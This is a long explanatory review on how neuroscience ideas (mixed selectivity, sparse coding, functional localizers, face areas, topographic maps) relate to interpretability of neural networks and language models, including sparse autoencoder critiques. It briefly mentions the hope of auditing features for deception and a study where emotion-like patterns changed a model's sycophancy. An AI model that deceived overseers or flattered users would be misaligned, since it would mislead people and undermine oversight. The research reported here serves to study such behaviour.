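Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. Let $p$ and $q$ be 1 for a light that is on and 0 for one that is off. If some neurons signal only $p$ and others only $q$, no weighted sum of their activity, compared with a threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases. Adding a neuron that fires only when both lights are on, so that its activity is $pq$, solves the problem:

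$p + q - 2pq$

This is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because the readout could already compute the plain sum $p + q$, so a neuron that signalled it would not help.

Rigotti and colleagues analysed neural recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The neurons' activity spanned many dimensions, as expected if many neurons mix the task variables nonlinearly. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity spanned fewer dimensions, but the researchers could still decode which pictures the monkeys had seen.

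A neuron with mixed selectivity looks much like a polysemantic unit in a language model, which responds to several unrelated things, but the explanations for the two are nearly opposite. Mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many neurons so that their combinations are easy to separate, whereas the usual explanation of polysemantic units, superposition, is that a network represents many features with only a few units. Victor Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2024, in a paper with "mixed selectivity" in its title, that some polysemanticity can also arise by chance during training.

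### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition works because most features are rare. Take two units and three features, and give each feature a direction in the plane of the units' activity, 120 degrees from the other two: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To read a feature, multiply the units' activity by the matching coordinates of the feature's direction and add the results. A rectifier, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, then cleans up the readings:

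| Active features | Activity of the two units | Raw readings | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readings are perfect. When two are active, each reading is half the true value, and when all three are active, the information is lost. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then more than one is active in only about one in a hundred of the moments when any are. If each is active half the time, more than one is active in over half of those moments.

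A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so larger networks have much more room for features.

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether a network would learn such an arrangement by itself. They made artificial data in which each feature $x_i$ was usually zero, and trained a small network to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them:

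$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$

Here ReLU is the rectifier, each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, each made of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

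Without the rectifier, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Its loss behaves roughly like

$\sum_i I_i (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap. In this linear case, fitting in an extra feature by overlapping directions always raises the second sum by at least as much as it lowers the first. The rectifier changes this balance because negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, so opposite pairs appear first. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap positively, by 0.31, and the network can remove small positive readings with a negative $b$.

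Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic experiments. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition also occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry does. Polysemantic units become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are more specific and therefore rarer, which supports their suspicion about superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) has since used a similar toy model to help explain why larger language models perform predictably better. In its simulations, networks represented each feature either almost fully or hardly at all. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, changed the amount of superposition.

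Superposition means that units are the wrong things to look at when interpreting a network. Elhage and colleagues suggested recovering the hidden directions after training. They called this "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem", although it would involve the activity of millions of units on billions of tokens.

### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

The tool that interpretability researchers settled on is the sparse autoencoder. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, $x$ is now the list of activations in one layer of a language model. An encoder turns it into a list of feature activities $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

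$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$

Training minimises

$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$

This is Olshausen and Field's objective in different notation. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the patterns $\phi_i$, $z$ replaces $a$, and $S$ is the absolute value. Unlike in their model, the autoencoder's activities cannot be negative, and its dictionary has many more features per dimension of $x$, often 16 to 64. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activities, a method called TopK.

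The main difference is that Olshausen and Field's program searches for the best activities for each patch, whereas the autoencoder computes them in a single pass through the encoder. The single pass takes far less computation, which matters with billions of tokens, but it loses the competition between patterns. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, an encoder that projects the input onto each direction gives 0.5 and 0.5 when two features are fully active. A search over non-negative activities finds the correct values, 1 and 1, apart from slight shrinkage due to the penalty. No other choice of encoder weights gives the correct values in one pass for every feature on its own and every pair.

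Applying the theory to language models also changed the role of the neurons. Olshausen and Field proposed that the activities of V1 neurons are themselves the sparse code, so the code can be read directly from the neurons. In a language model, the units' activities are a dense mixture of features, from which researchers have to reconstruct the sparse code. Using a sparse autoencoder to do this therefore does not imply that the model contains anything like the autoencoder.

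### Dictionaries for language models

Researchers had applied sparse coding to language well before 2022. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists nine attempts between 1989 and 2021 to extract readable codes from representations of words. In one, from 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues showed people the top words for one dimension of a representation, along with a word that didn't belong, and asked them to pick out the odd one. People succeeded 46% of the time with an ordinary dense representation and 92% with a sparse one. The sparse representation did not predict fMRI responses any better than the dense one.

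Olshausen helped bring the method to transformers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors also included Yann LeCun, applied sparse coding to BERT, a language model from Google. It used the older kind of inference, searching for the activities anew for each input. One feature responded to "left" as a verb ("he left the house") but not as a direction. In an early layer, it identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5% (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms), about the same as a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

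Sparse autoencoders came into wide use in 2023, after an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) at about the same time as a team led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic published similar work. The Anthropic team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 units and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Arabic script more cleanly than any individual unit did.

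In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. However, about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

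Anthropic has since looked for more human-sounding concepts. In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported patterns of activity in Claude for emotions such as happiness, anger, loneliness and calm. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, which summarises the study, strengthening or weakening these patterns changes the model's behaviour, including how sycophantic it is. A "loving" pattern becomes stronger just before the model replies, whatever emotion the user has expressed.

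The patterns represent the emotion relevant to the current words, not a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that persistent activity maintains an emotional state, as it might in an animal whose fear outlasts the threat. A transformer has less need for such a state because it can use attention to retrieve information from earlier text. The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. Nor does the study establish the summary's stronger conclusion that the model has no feelings of its own.

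### How much came from neuroscience?

Elhage and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field for the assumption that features of the natural world are rare, and they thank the neuroscientists Yamins and Mineault. But they say the superposition hypothesis arose from the puzzle of polysemantic units, and much of their mathematics comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. They also say the neuroscience literature may have terms they don't know. They cite nothing on mixed selectivity, which supports the view that interpretability researchers found that phenomenon independently.

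Other researchers acknowledge the influence of neuroscience more directly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe superposition in visual data as, "under a different name", one of the founding observations of computational neuroscience. Klindt and colleagues trace the term "superposition" to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 defined a superposed representation of two things as the sum of their separate representations.

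Sparse coding passed from models of V1 into machine learning long before researchers applied it to language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2006 machine-learning paper on faster sparse coding, and engineers were training sparse autoencoders on images by the early 2010s. The connection with theoretical neuroscience has survived, however. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Olshausen and Field. It also cites work by two researchers from the Berkeley centre where Olshausen works, on when a sparse dictionary has only one solution.

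Sparse coding did pass from neuroscience to interpretability, although largely through engineers. It also meets this report's test for a productive transfer, since interpretability researchers still use the method. It is much less certain that the features it finds are the ones a language model uses.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders with a basic control, comparing trained networks with random ones. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of each model with random weights. They had another language model describe what activated each of 100 features per autoencoder, then use the description to predict whether marked words really activated that feature.

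In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. Their accuracy was near chance in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the descriptions worked better for the trained versions than for the random ones, which agrees with Anthropic's results on a one-layer model.

Heap and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a random network's activations are already sparse, because they still indicate which word the network has just read and any given word is rare. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one word or piece of a word, while those from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of inputs. The usual scores don't reflect this difference, because a feature that responds only to the word *bridge* is easy to describe and check.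 The study is therefore evidence against the scores, and only indirectly against the features.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either its feature directions or its encoder weights at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. The restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones:

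| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The encoder in these versions still learns when to use each fixed direction, so they are not entirely random. But if the learned directions were the model's true features, replacing them should have worsened the results more.

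Korznikov and colleagues ran a second experiment on artificial data whose true features were known. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but a close variant called BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct data well without finding the right features, though this failure isn't inevitable.

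### Weak probes and unstable dictionaries

If sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts a model uses, they should help to detect those concepts when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They considered a practitioner who trains probes with several standard methods and keeps the one that does best on held-out data.

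Adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to the practitioner's options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also produced no average gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did at least as well as these probes when training data was wrongly labelled or test examples were unlike the training ones. Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the paper, led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

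Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On a small Pythia model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 features. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others.

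Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a single run misses things that the model may well represent. Although TopK succeeded on the artificial data, it was less stable than autoencoders with the older penalty on the sum of activities, the version closest to Olshausen and Field's.

Training sparse autoencoders on more data can make their features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one model, the share of features that closely matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would stop training far too early to get reproducible features.

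### What the critics have not shown

Ghosh and colleagues also summarise two replies to the instability problem. One group found that dictionaries from different runs, and even from different language models, cover similar spaces overall. Another found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. It also found that these features lie within small groups of dimensions that do reappear from run to run, so two runs may find the same plane but different axes within it.

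As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if a language model rarely mentions salt without pepper, an autoencoder could reasonably learn "salt and pepper" as one feature. Neuroscientists faced a milder version of this problem because their important 1996 finding, that the learned patterns were local, oriented stripes, didn't depend on getting the same 192 stripes every time.

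That defence is weaker for interpretability, because researchers often want to make claims about one particular feature. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature in a model so that someone could check that none of them takes part in deception. A dictionary cannot support that check if it shares a third of its features with the one from the next training run.

In *Position* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues respond to the probing results by arguing that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to acting on concepts the researcher can already name, but useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe is trained on labelled examples of a concept, so it cannot find an unexpected one. This is a good argument, but it limits autoencoders to suggesting hypotheses that other experiments have to test.

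By late 2026, the evidence best supported that more modest role. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, and critics now propose random baselines and reproducibility checks as routine parts of the method. The steering experiments, in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge, remain the strongest evidence for individual features. They show that a direction can influence the model in the expected way, but not that the model normally uses it.

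### Back to the brain

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) proposed a cycle in which researchers use neuroscience methods to help interpret AI systems, then bring interpretability methods back to neuroscience. Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to neuroscience in this way, mostly through work on artificial networks.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied a TopK autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings from visual cortex. It notes that neuroscientists had used sparse autoencoders more than twenty years earlier, but not on transformers of this kind. Such transformers predict neural activity well but are hard to interpret, so it makes sense to break their activations into features. These are features of the transformer, however, and physiologists would still have to test whether anything in the cortex corresponds to them.

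Brain-imaging studies take a similar approach. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) adapts the language-model technique to link an image network's features with the human visual cortex. The 2026 fMRI study described earlier does the same for text, predicting brain responses to language from sparse features and a measure of how unexpected each word is. Both studies train the autoencoder on the artificial network and use the scans only to compare its features with the brain.

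One reason is that brain scanning produces little data. A scanner that takes an image every two seconds produces 1,800 an hour, so it would need nearly 2,800 hours to match the 5 million samples with which Ghosh and colleagues reproduced 2% of their features. The comparison is rough because brain scans and a language model's activations differ in noise and number of dimensions. Still, a dictionary learned directly from one person's scans would probably be very unstable. Learning the features from a network avoids the shortage, because a network can supply unlimited noiseless activity, but this method will miss any feature that the brain has and the network lacks.

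In language models, adding one direction to the activity for "good" produces its opposite, "bad", and adding another produces the Spanish "bueno". Serre and Pavlick suggest that if the brain organises concepts in the same way, the difference between its responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between its responses to "hot" and "cold". Neuroscientists could test this prediction without an autoencoder, using electrode recordings from people who hear or read such pairs.

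## Do artificial networks develop specialised regions for faces, words and language?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that a model spreads over many units. Brain scans show specialisation on a much coarser scale, in patches of cortex that respond mainly to one kind of thing. The best known is the fusiform face area. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, responded significantly more to the faces. In further tests the same patch responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands.

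Neuroscientists have since found similar category-selective regions for scenes, bodies and written words. They now treat the fusiform face area as one part of a larger face network (Grill-Spector, Weiner and colleagues, 2018, *The functional neuroanatomy of face perception*).

### The functional localizer

These regions sit in slightly different places in different people, so researchers have to find them afresh in each person. They do this with a short experiment, the functional localizer:

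1. Choose two sets of stimuli that differ in the property of interest and are otherwise as alike as possible. For faces, the second set might be objects. For language, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced a contrast between sentences and strings of non-words in 2010.
2. For each voxel, compare the average responses to the two sets, $m_A$ and $m_B$, allowing for how much the responses vary within each set ($s_A$ and $s_B$) and how many stimuli each contains ($n_A$ and $n_B$):

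$t = \dfrac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$

3. Keep the voxels whose $t$ exceeds a threshold, and test them on new data, because some will have passed by luck.

The same arithmetic applies to a unit in an artificial network. Suppose its activation averages 3 for sentences and 2 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 in each set. Then $t$ is 5.5 with 240 stimuli per set and 1.1 with ten.

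The result also depends on the threshold for selecting units. Some researchers keep every unit that passes a significance test, and may find none. Others keep a fixed share, such as the top 1%, which always produces a "network", even if the model doesn't have one.

### One network for faces and objects

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez, Kanwisher and colleagues (2022) asked why the brain processes faces separately from objects. They first trained two convolutional networks of the same design, one to tell people's faces apart and one to categorise objects. Each did poorly at the other's task, so the features that suit one task evidently don't suit the other.

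Researchers trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects, then ablated the units that mattered most for each task. Removing the face units mainly damaged face recognition, and removing the object units mainly damaged object recognition. The early layers served both tasks, and the separation appeared in the later ones. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

Kanwisher said in the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the networks had developed this specialisation "without being given a face-specific nudge". The architecture contained no such nudge, but the training was less neutral because the network had to name individual people while naming only the kind of each object.

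### A network without labels

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures without labels, so nothing in the training identified faces or any other category. The training method rewarded the network for giving similar outputs to two distorted copies of the same picture and for keeping the output's dimensions as unrelated to each other as possible.

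To find category-selective units, one study showed an artificial network 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, plus 144 scrambled pictures. It counted a unit as face-selective only if the unit responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other sets. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and these units kept their preferences on a new set of 400 pictures.

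To test whether these units mattered, Prince and colleagues trained a simple readout to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then set all the face-selective units to zero. ImageNet has no class for human faces. Accuracy fell most for several breeds of dog and for things that people appear with in photographs, such as seat belts and cradles. For the ten most affected classes, accuracy (how often the right class was among the readout's top five guesses) fell by 53.2 percentage points. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. Removing random groups of units of the same size had no such selective effect. The drop may have been so large because all the face-selective units were removed and none were left to compensate.

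Prince and colleagues also used the selective units to predict brain scans, under stricter rules than most encoding models follow. They predicted face-selective voxels from face-selective units only, and allowed only a few weights, all positive. Predictions correlated with measured responses at 0.58 in the fusiform face area, 0.69 in a scene region, 0.48 in a body region and 0.28 in a word region. A version of AlexNet trained only to identify 3,372 people reached 0.32 in the fusiform face area. With ordinary regression, even scene-selective units predicted the face regions reasonably well, because the regression could give them negative weights. An unconstrained encoding model can therefore score well even when its units and the voxels prefer completely different things.

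The 515 test pictures were varied natural scenes, so these correlations mostly reflect how a region separates faces from everything else, and much less how it tells one face from another. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* suggests that this second ability matters. In that study, researchers fitted a separate network to the responses of each of several brain regions, and the one fitted to the fusiform face area was the best at identifying faces. Janini (2025) tested another label-free network and found further support for Prince's account, along with specific shortcomings. Learning without labels seems to explain why face-selective units appear, but not yet everything the face area does.

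### Face units before any training

Some face-selective units exist before a network has learned anything. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, ran a localizer on AlexNet with random weights. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures, compared with about 43 expected by chance at their significance threshold of 0.001. These units responded less to scrambled faces, and a classifier using only these units detected faces about as well as one using the whole layer.

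Baek and colleagues call the selectivity for faces in untrained networks innate, but these networks also had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including gazanias, a kind of flower. In one analysis, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns, so such preferences alone don't show that a detector is inborn. Baek and colleagues suggest that images of things with a simple, consistent layout stand out from other images even after a network with random weights processes them.

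Prince and colleagues ran the same control and found the evidence less convincing. In their untrained network, 14.6% of the units in the late layer passed the localizer, but their average $t$ was half that of the trained network's units (6.6 against 13.4), and their preferences did not carry over to new pictures. Baek's units did respond to new faces. The results may differ partly because Prince and colleagues replaced the pictures in every category, which is a harder test.

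### The language localizer in language models

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe the brain's language network as a set of strongly connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The network responds to language whether a person hears or reads it, and damage to the network impairs language.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied Fedorenko's contrast to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve items long. They ranked the units at the outputs of all layers by $t$-value and took the top 1% as the model's language network. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

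Setting the selected units to zero made Mistral 7B continue "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". With the same number of random units set to zero, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models and three sets of language tests, setting 0.125% of units to zero had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations when the units were the selected ones and 0.1 when they were random. Much like the human language network, the selected units responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences built from invented words, and least to scrambled invented words.

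Other studies have found small groups of units that matter for grammar. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's units changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% when random units were disabled. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) used a narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that several kinds of agreement share units.

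Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that AlKhamissi's ablations may have broken the models by disturbing outlier units. Language models have a few units with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them ruins the output whatever they represent. Hanna and colleagues think a localizer is prone to select these units because their activations are large. The $t$ statistic weakens this last point, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its $t$ unchanged. But a few outliers among the selected units would be enough to ruin the output, and random sets would usually miss them.

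Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. Each circuit was a small set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on a task when every other connection carried activations from a contrasting input. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. If models had a single language network, the circuits for the form tasks should overlap heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, barely more than the 0.11 between form tasks and use tasks. A different test did show some separation, because the circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed use tasks.

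### Looking for reasoning and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from brain research. One contrasts hard with easy arithmetic to find the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. The other contrasts stories about a person's false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph or map to find the regions people use to reason about other minds. Ablating the units found with these localizers had the expected selective effect in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for social reasoning.

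A larger study from the same group, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. Removing the most selective 1% of units did no more damage than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the arithmetic units also hurt social reasoning more than removing the social units did.

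The social localizer has only ten stories in each set, which may be part of the problem. Even if no unit distinguished the two sets, about one in a hundred would have a $t$ above 2.5 by chance, and a top-1% rule would select those units. In a brain scan, a real region usually appears as a cluster of neighbouring voxels, which helps to rule out flukes, but this check is not available for units scattered through a model.

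*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied eight localizers to 20 language models. The selections were reproducible when some of the stimuli were held out, but different localizers could select different units, so using more localizers does not necessarily establish whether a model has specialised regions.

### Forty-six tasks and a different instrument

The strongest evidence for specialisation in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026, with Fedorenko among the senior authors), which kept the neuroscientists' list of networks but replaced the localizer. The researchers gave six models 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem was paired with a slightly altered version that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

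They estimated how much each unit contributes to the answer with attribution patching, a method from interpretability:

$\text{effect of unit } k \approx (a'_k - a_k) \, \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}$

Here $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are the unit's activations on the original and altered problems, and $m$ is how much higher the model scores the original answer than the altered one. If a unit's activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, swapping in the new activation should lower $m$ by about 1.2. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all units at once.

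For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of units. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,000 units, that means about 230 in common compared with about 60, where chance would give one. They then replaced the activations of one task's top units and measured the damage to other tasks:

| Units from | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
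|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Shared vocabulary might explain the separation between kinds of reasoning, since social problems, for example, all mention people and feelings. GPT-2, a much older model that performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, serves as a control. It also represents the meanings of such words, but its units separated only language from everything else, not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

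Han and colleagues may have succeeded where Jamaa and colleagues failed because they used larger models on average and many more problems. They also chose units by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas a localizer chooses them by how differently they respond. The difference in ablation method is a less likely explanation, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the units to zero. On balance, the earlier failures were probably due more to the localizers than to the models.

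### A set of units is not yet a region

Which units count as "language units" depends on the contrast used to identify them. AlKhamissi's units distinguish language from gibberish, and removing them leaves a model unable to understand any question posed in words. Han's units distinguish, for example, singular subjects from plural ones, and removing them causes grammatical errors but leaves reasoning largely intact.

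An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, compares the ablated models to stroke patients who have severe language problems but keep their other abilities. According to AlKhamissi's paper, however, the models do not show this pattern, since they receive every task as text. Han's results come closer to the pattern seen in these patients.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that ablating units selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. Ablating units selective for English was expected to hurt English more, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17. Which language looked selective, and how cleanly, also depended on how the researchers scored importance.

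*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed selected units in a model until its mistakes resembled those of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Disturbing the same number of random units matched the patients' overall pattern of errors equally well. A model that makes humanlike errors after damage therefore need not contain anything like a human language area.

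The neurons in a brain region also lie close together, so a single stroke can destroy many of them. In Han's models, units for all four domains were mixed together in the same middle and late layers, and an ordinary transformer gives the units within a layer no spatial positions. The models have specialised sets of units, but "region" is at best a metaphor unless researchers arrange the units in space, as some have done.

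### Does the brain need an inborn face module?

Neuroscientists have also used artificial networks to argue about why the brain has specialised regions. If a network with no built-in mechanism for faces develops separate units for them, then the existence of a face area in the brain is not, by itself, evidence that evolution built it. Kanwisher told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". *A tale of two lexica* makes a similar case for the brain's word areas, using networks trained on spoken words.

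The argument extends to behaviour. People are disproportionately bad at recognising upside-down faces, which psychologists long took as evidence that faces are special. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition*, found the same weakness in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained on objects. They also found that a network trained to tell cars apart had trouble with upside-down cars.

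Han and colleagues argue that their results count against another explanation, that brains specialise to save energy. Using separate neurons for each kind of task keeps most neurons inactive at any moment, which matters because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active units, yet the models specialised anyway. Saving energy may still contribute to specialisation in brains, but specialisation evidently doesn't require it.

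Nativists, who think the face area is largely inborn, can accept all of this. The networks show that learning could produce such an area, but not that it does so in babies. Evolution also optimises, so it might have produced the same solution in a form that is inherited. Heather Kosakowski's scans of awake infants, described in Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*, found regions selective for faces, places and bodies at two to nine months. Baek and colleagues also cite studies that found face-selective areas in adults blind from birth.

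Monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas. Similarly, training Baek's networks on pictures without recognisable faces weakened the selectivity of their face units, and adding faces to the training set strengthened it. The evidence fits a rough bias, present at birth, that sharpens with experience of faces and fades without it, though the bias need not be a template of a face.

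Even if learning builds the face area, the area might still work in a special way. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face neurons in monkeys first use a code that applies to objects in general, then switch in under 20 milliseconds to one specific to faces. AlexNet computes each layer only once per picture, so it cannot reproduce such a switch.

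The infant scans raise the question of whether two months of visual experience is enough for face areas to develop through learning. A two-month-old has seen far less, and with much less variety, than a network trained on 1.2 million varied photographs. Prince and colleagues point to recordings from cameras worn on infants' heads as more realistic training material. If networks trained only on such footage from the first two months of life still developed face-selective units, the early appearance of face areas would be much weaker evidence for an inborn module.

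## Does arranging a network's units in a map make it more like a brain or easier to read?

The units within a layer of an ordinary transformer have no positions, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Since about 2019, researchers have given units positions and trained networks to develop maps like those in the brain. Some wanted to explain the cortex, and others hoped a network with a map would be easier to understand.

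### Pinwheels, patches and short wiring

In a topographic map, neurons with similar responses lie close together. In V1 of monkeys and cats, the preferred orientation changes smoothly from neuron to neuron. In some places, neurons preferring every orientation are arranged around a central point in a pattern called a pinwheel. A square millimetre of macaque V1 has about three pinwheels. Later in the visual pathway, neurons that prefer faces gather in patches. One stretch of cortex can hold several maps. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* shows that the region around the fusiform face area has maps of position in the visual field, curvature, colour, object size, and whether an object is animate.

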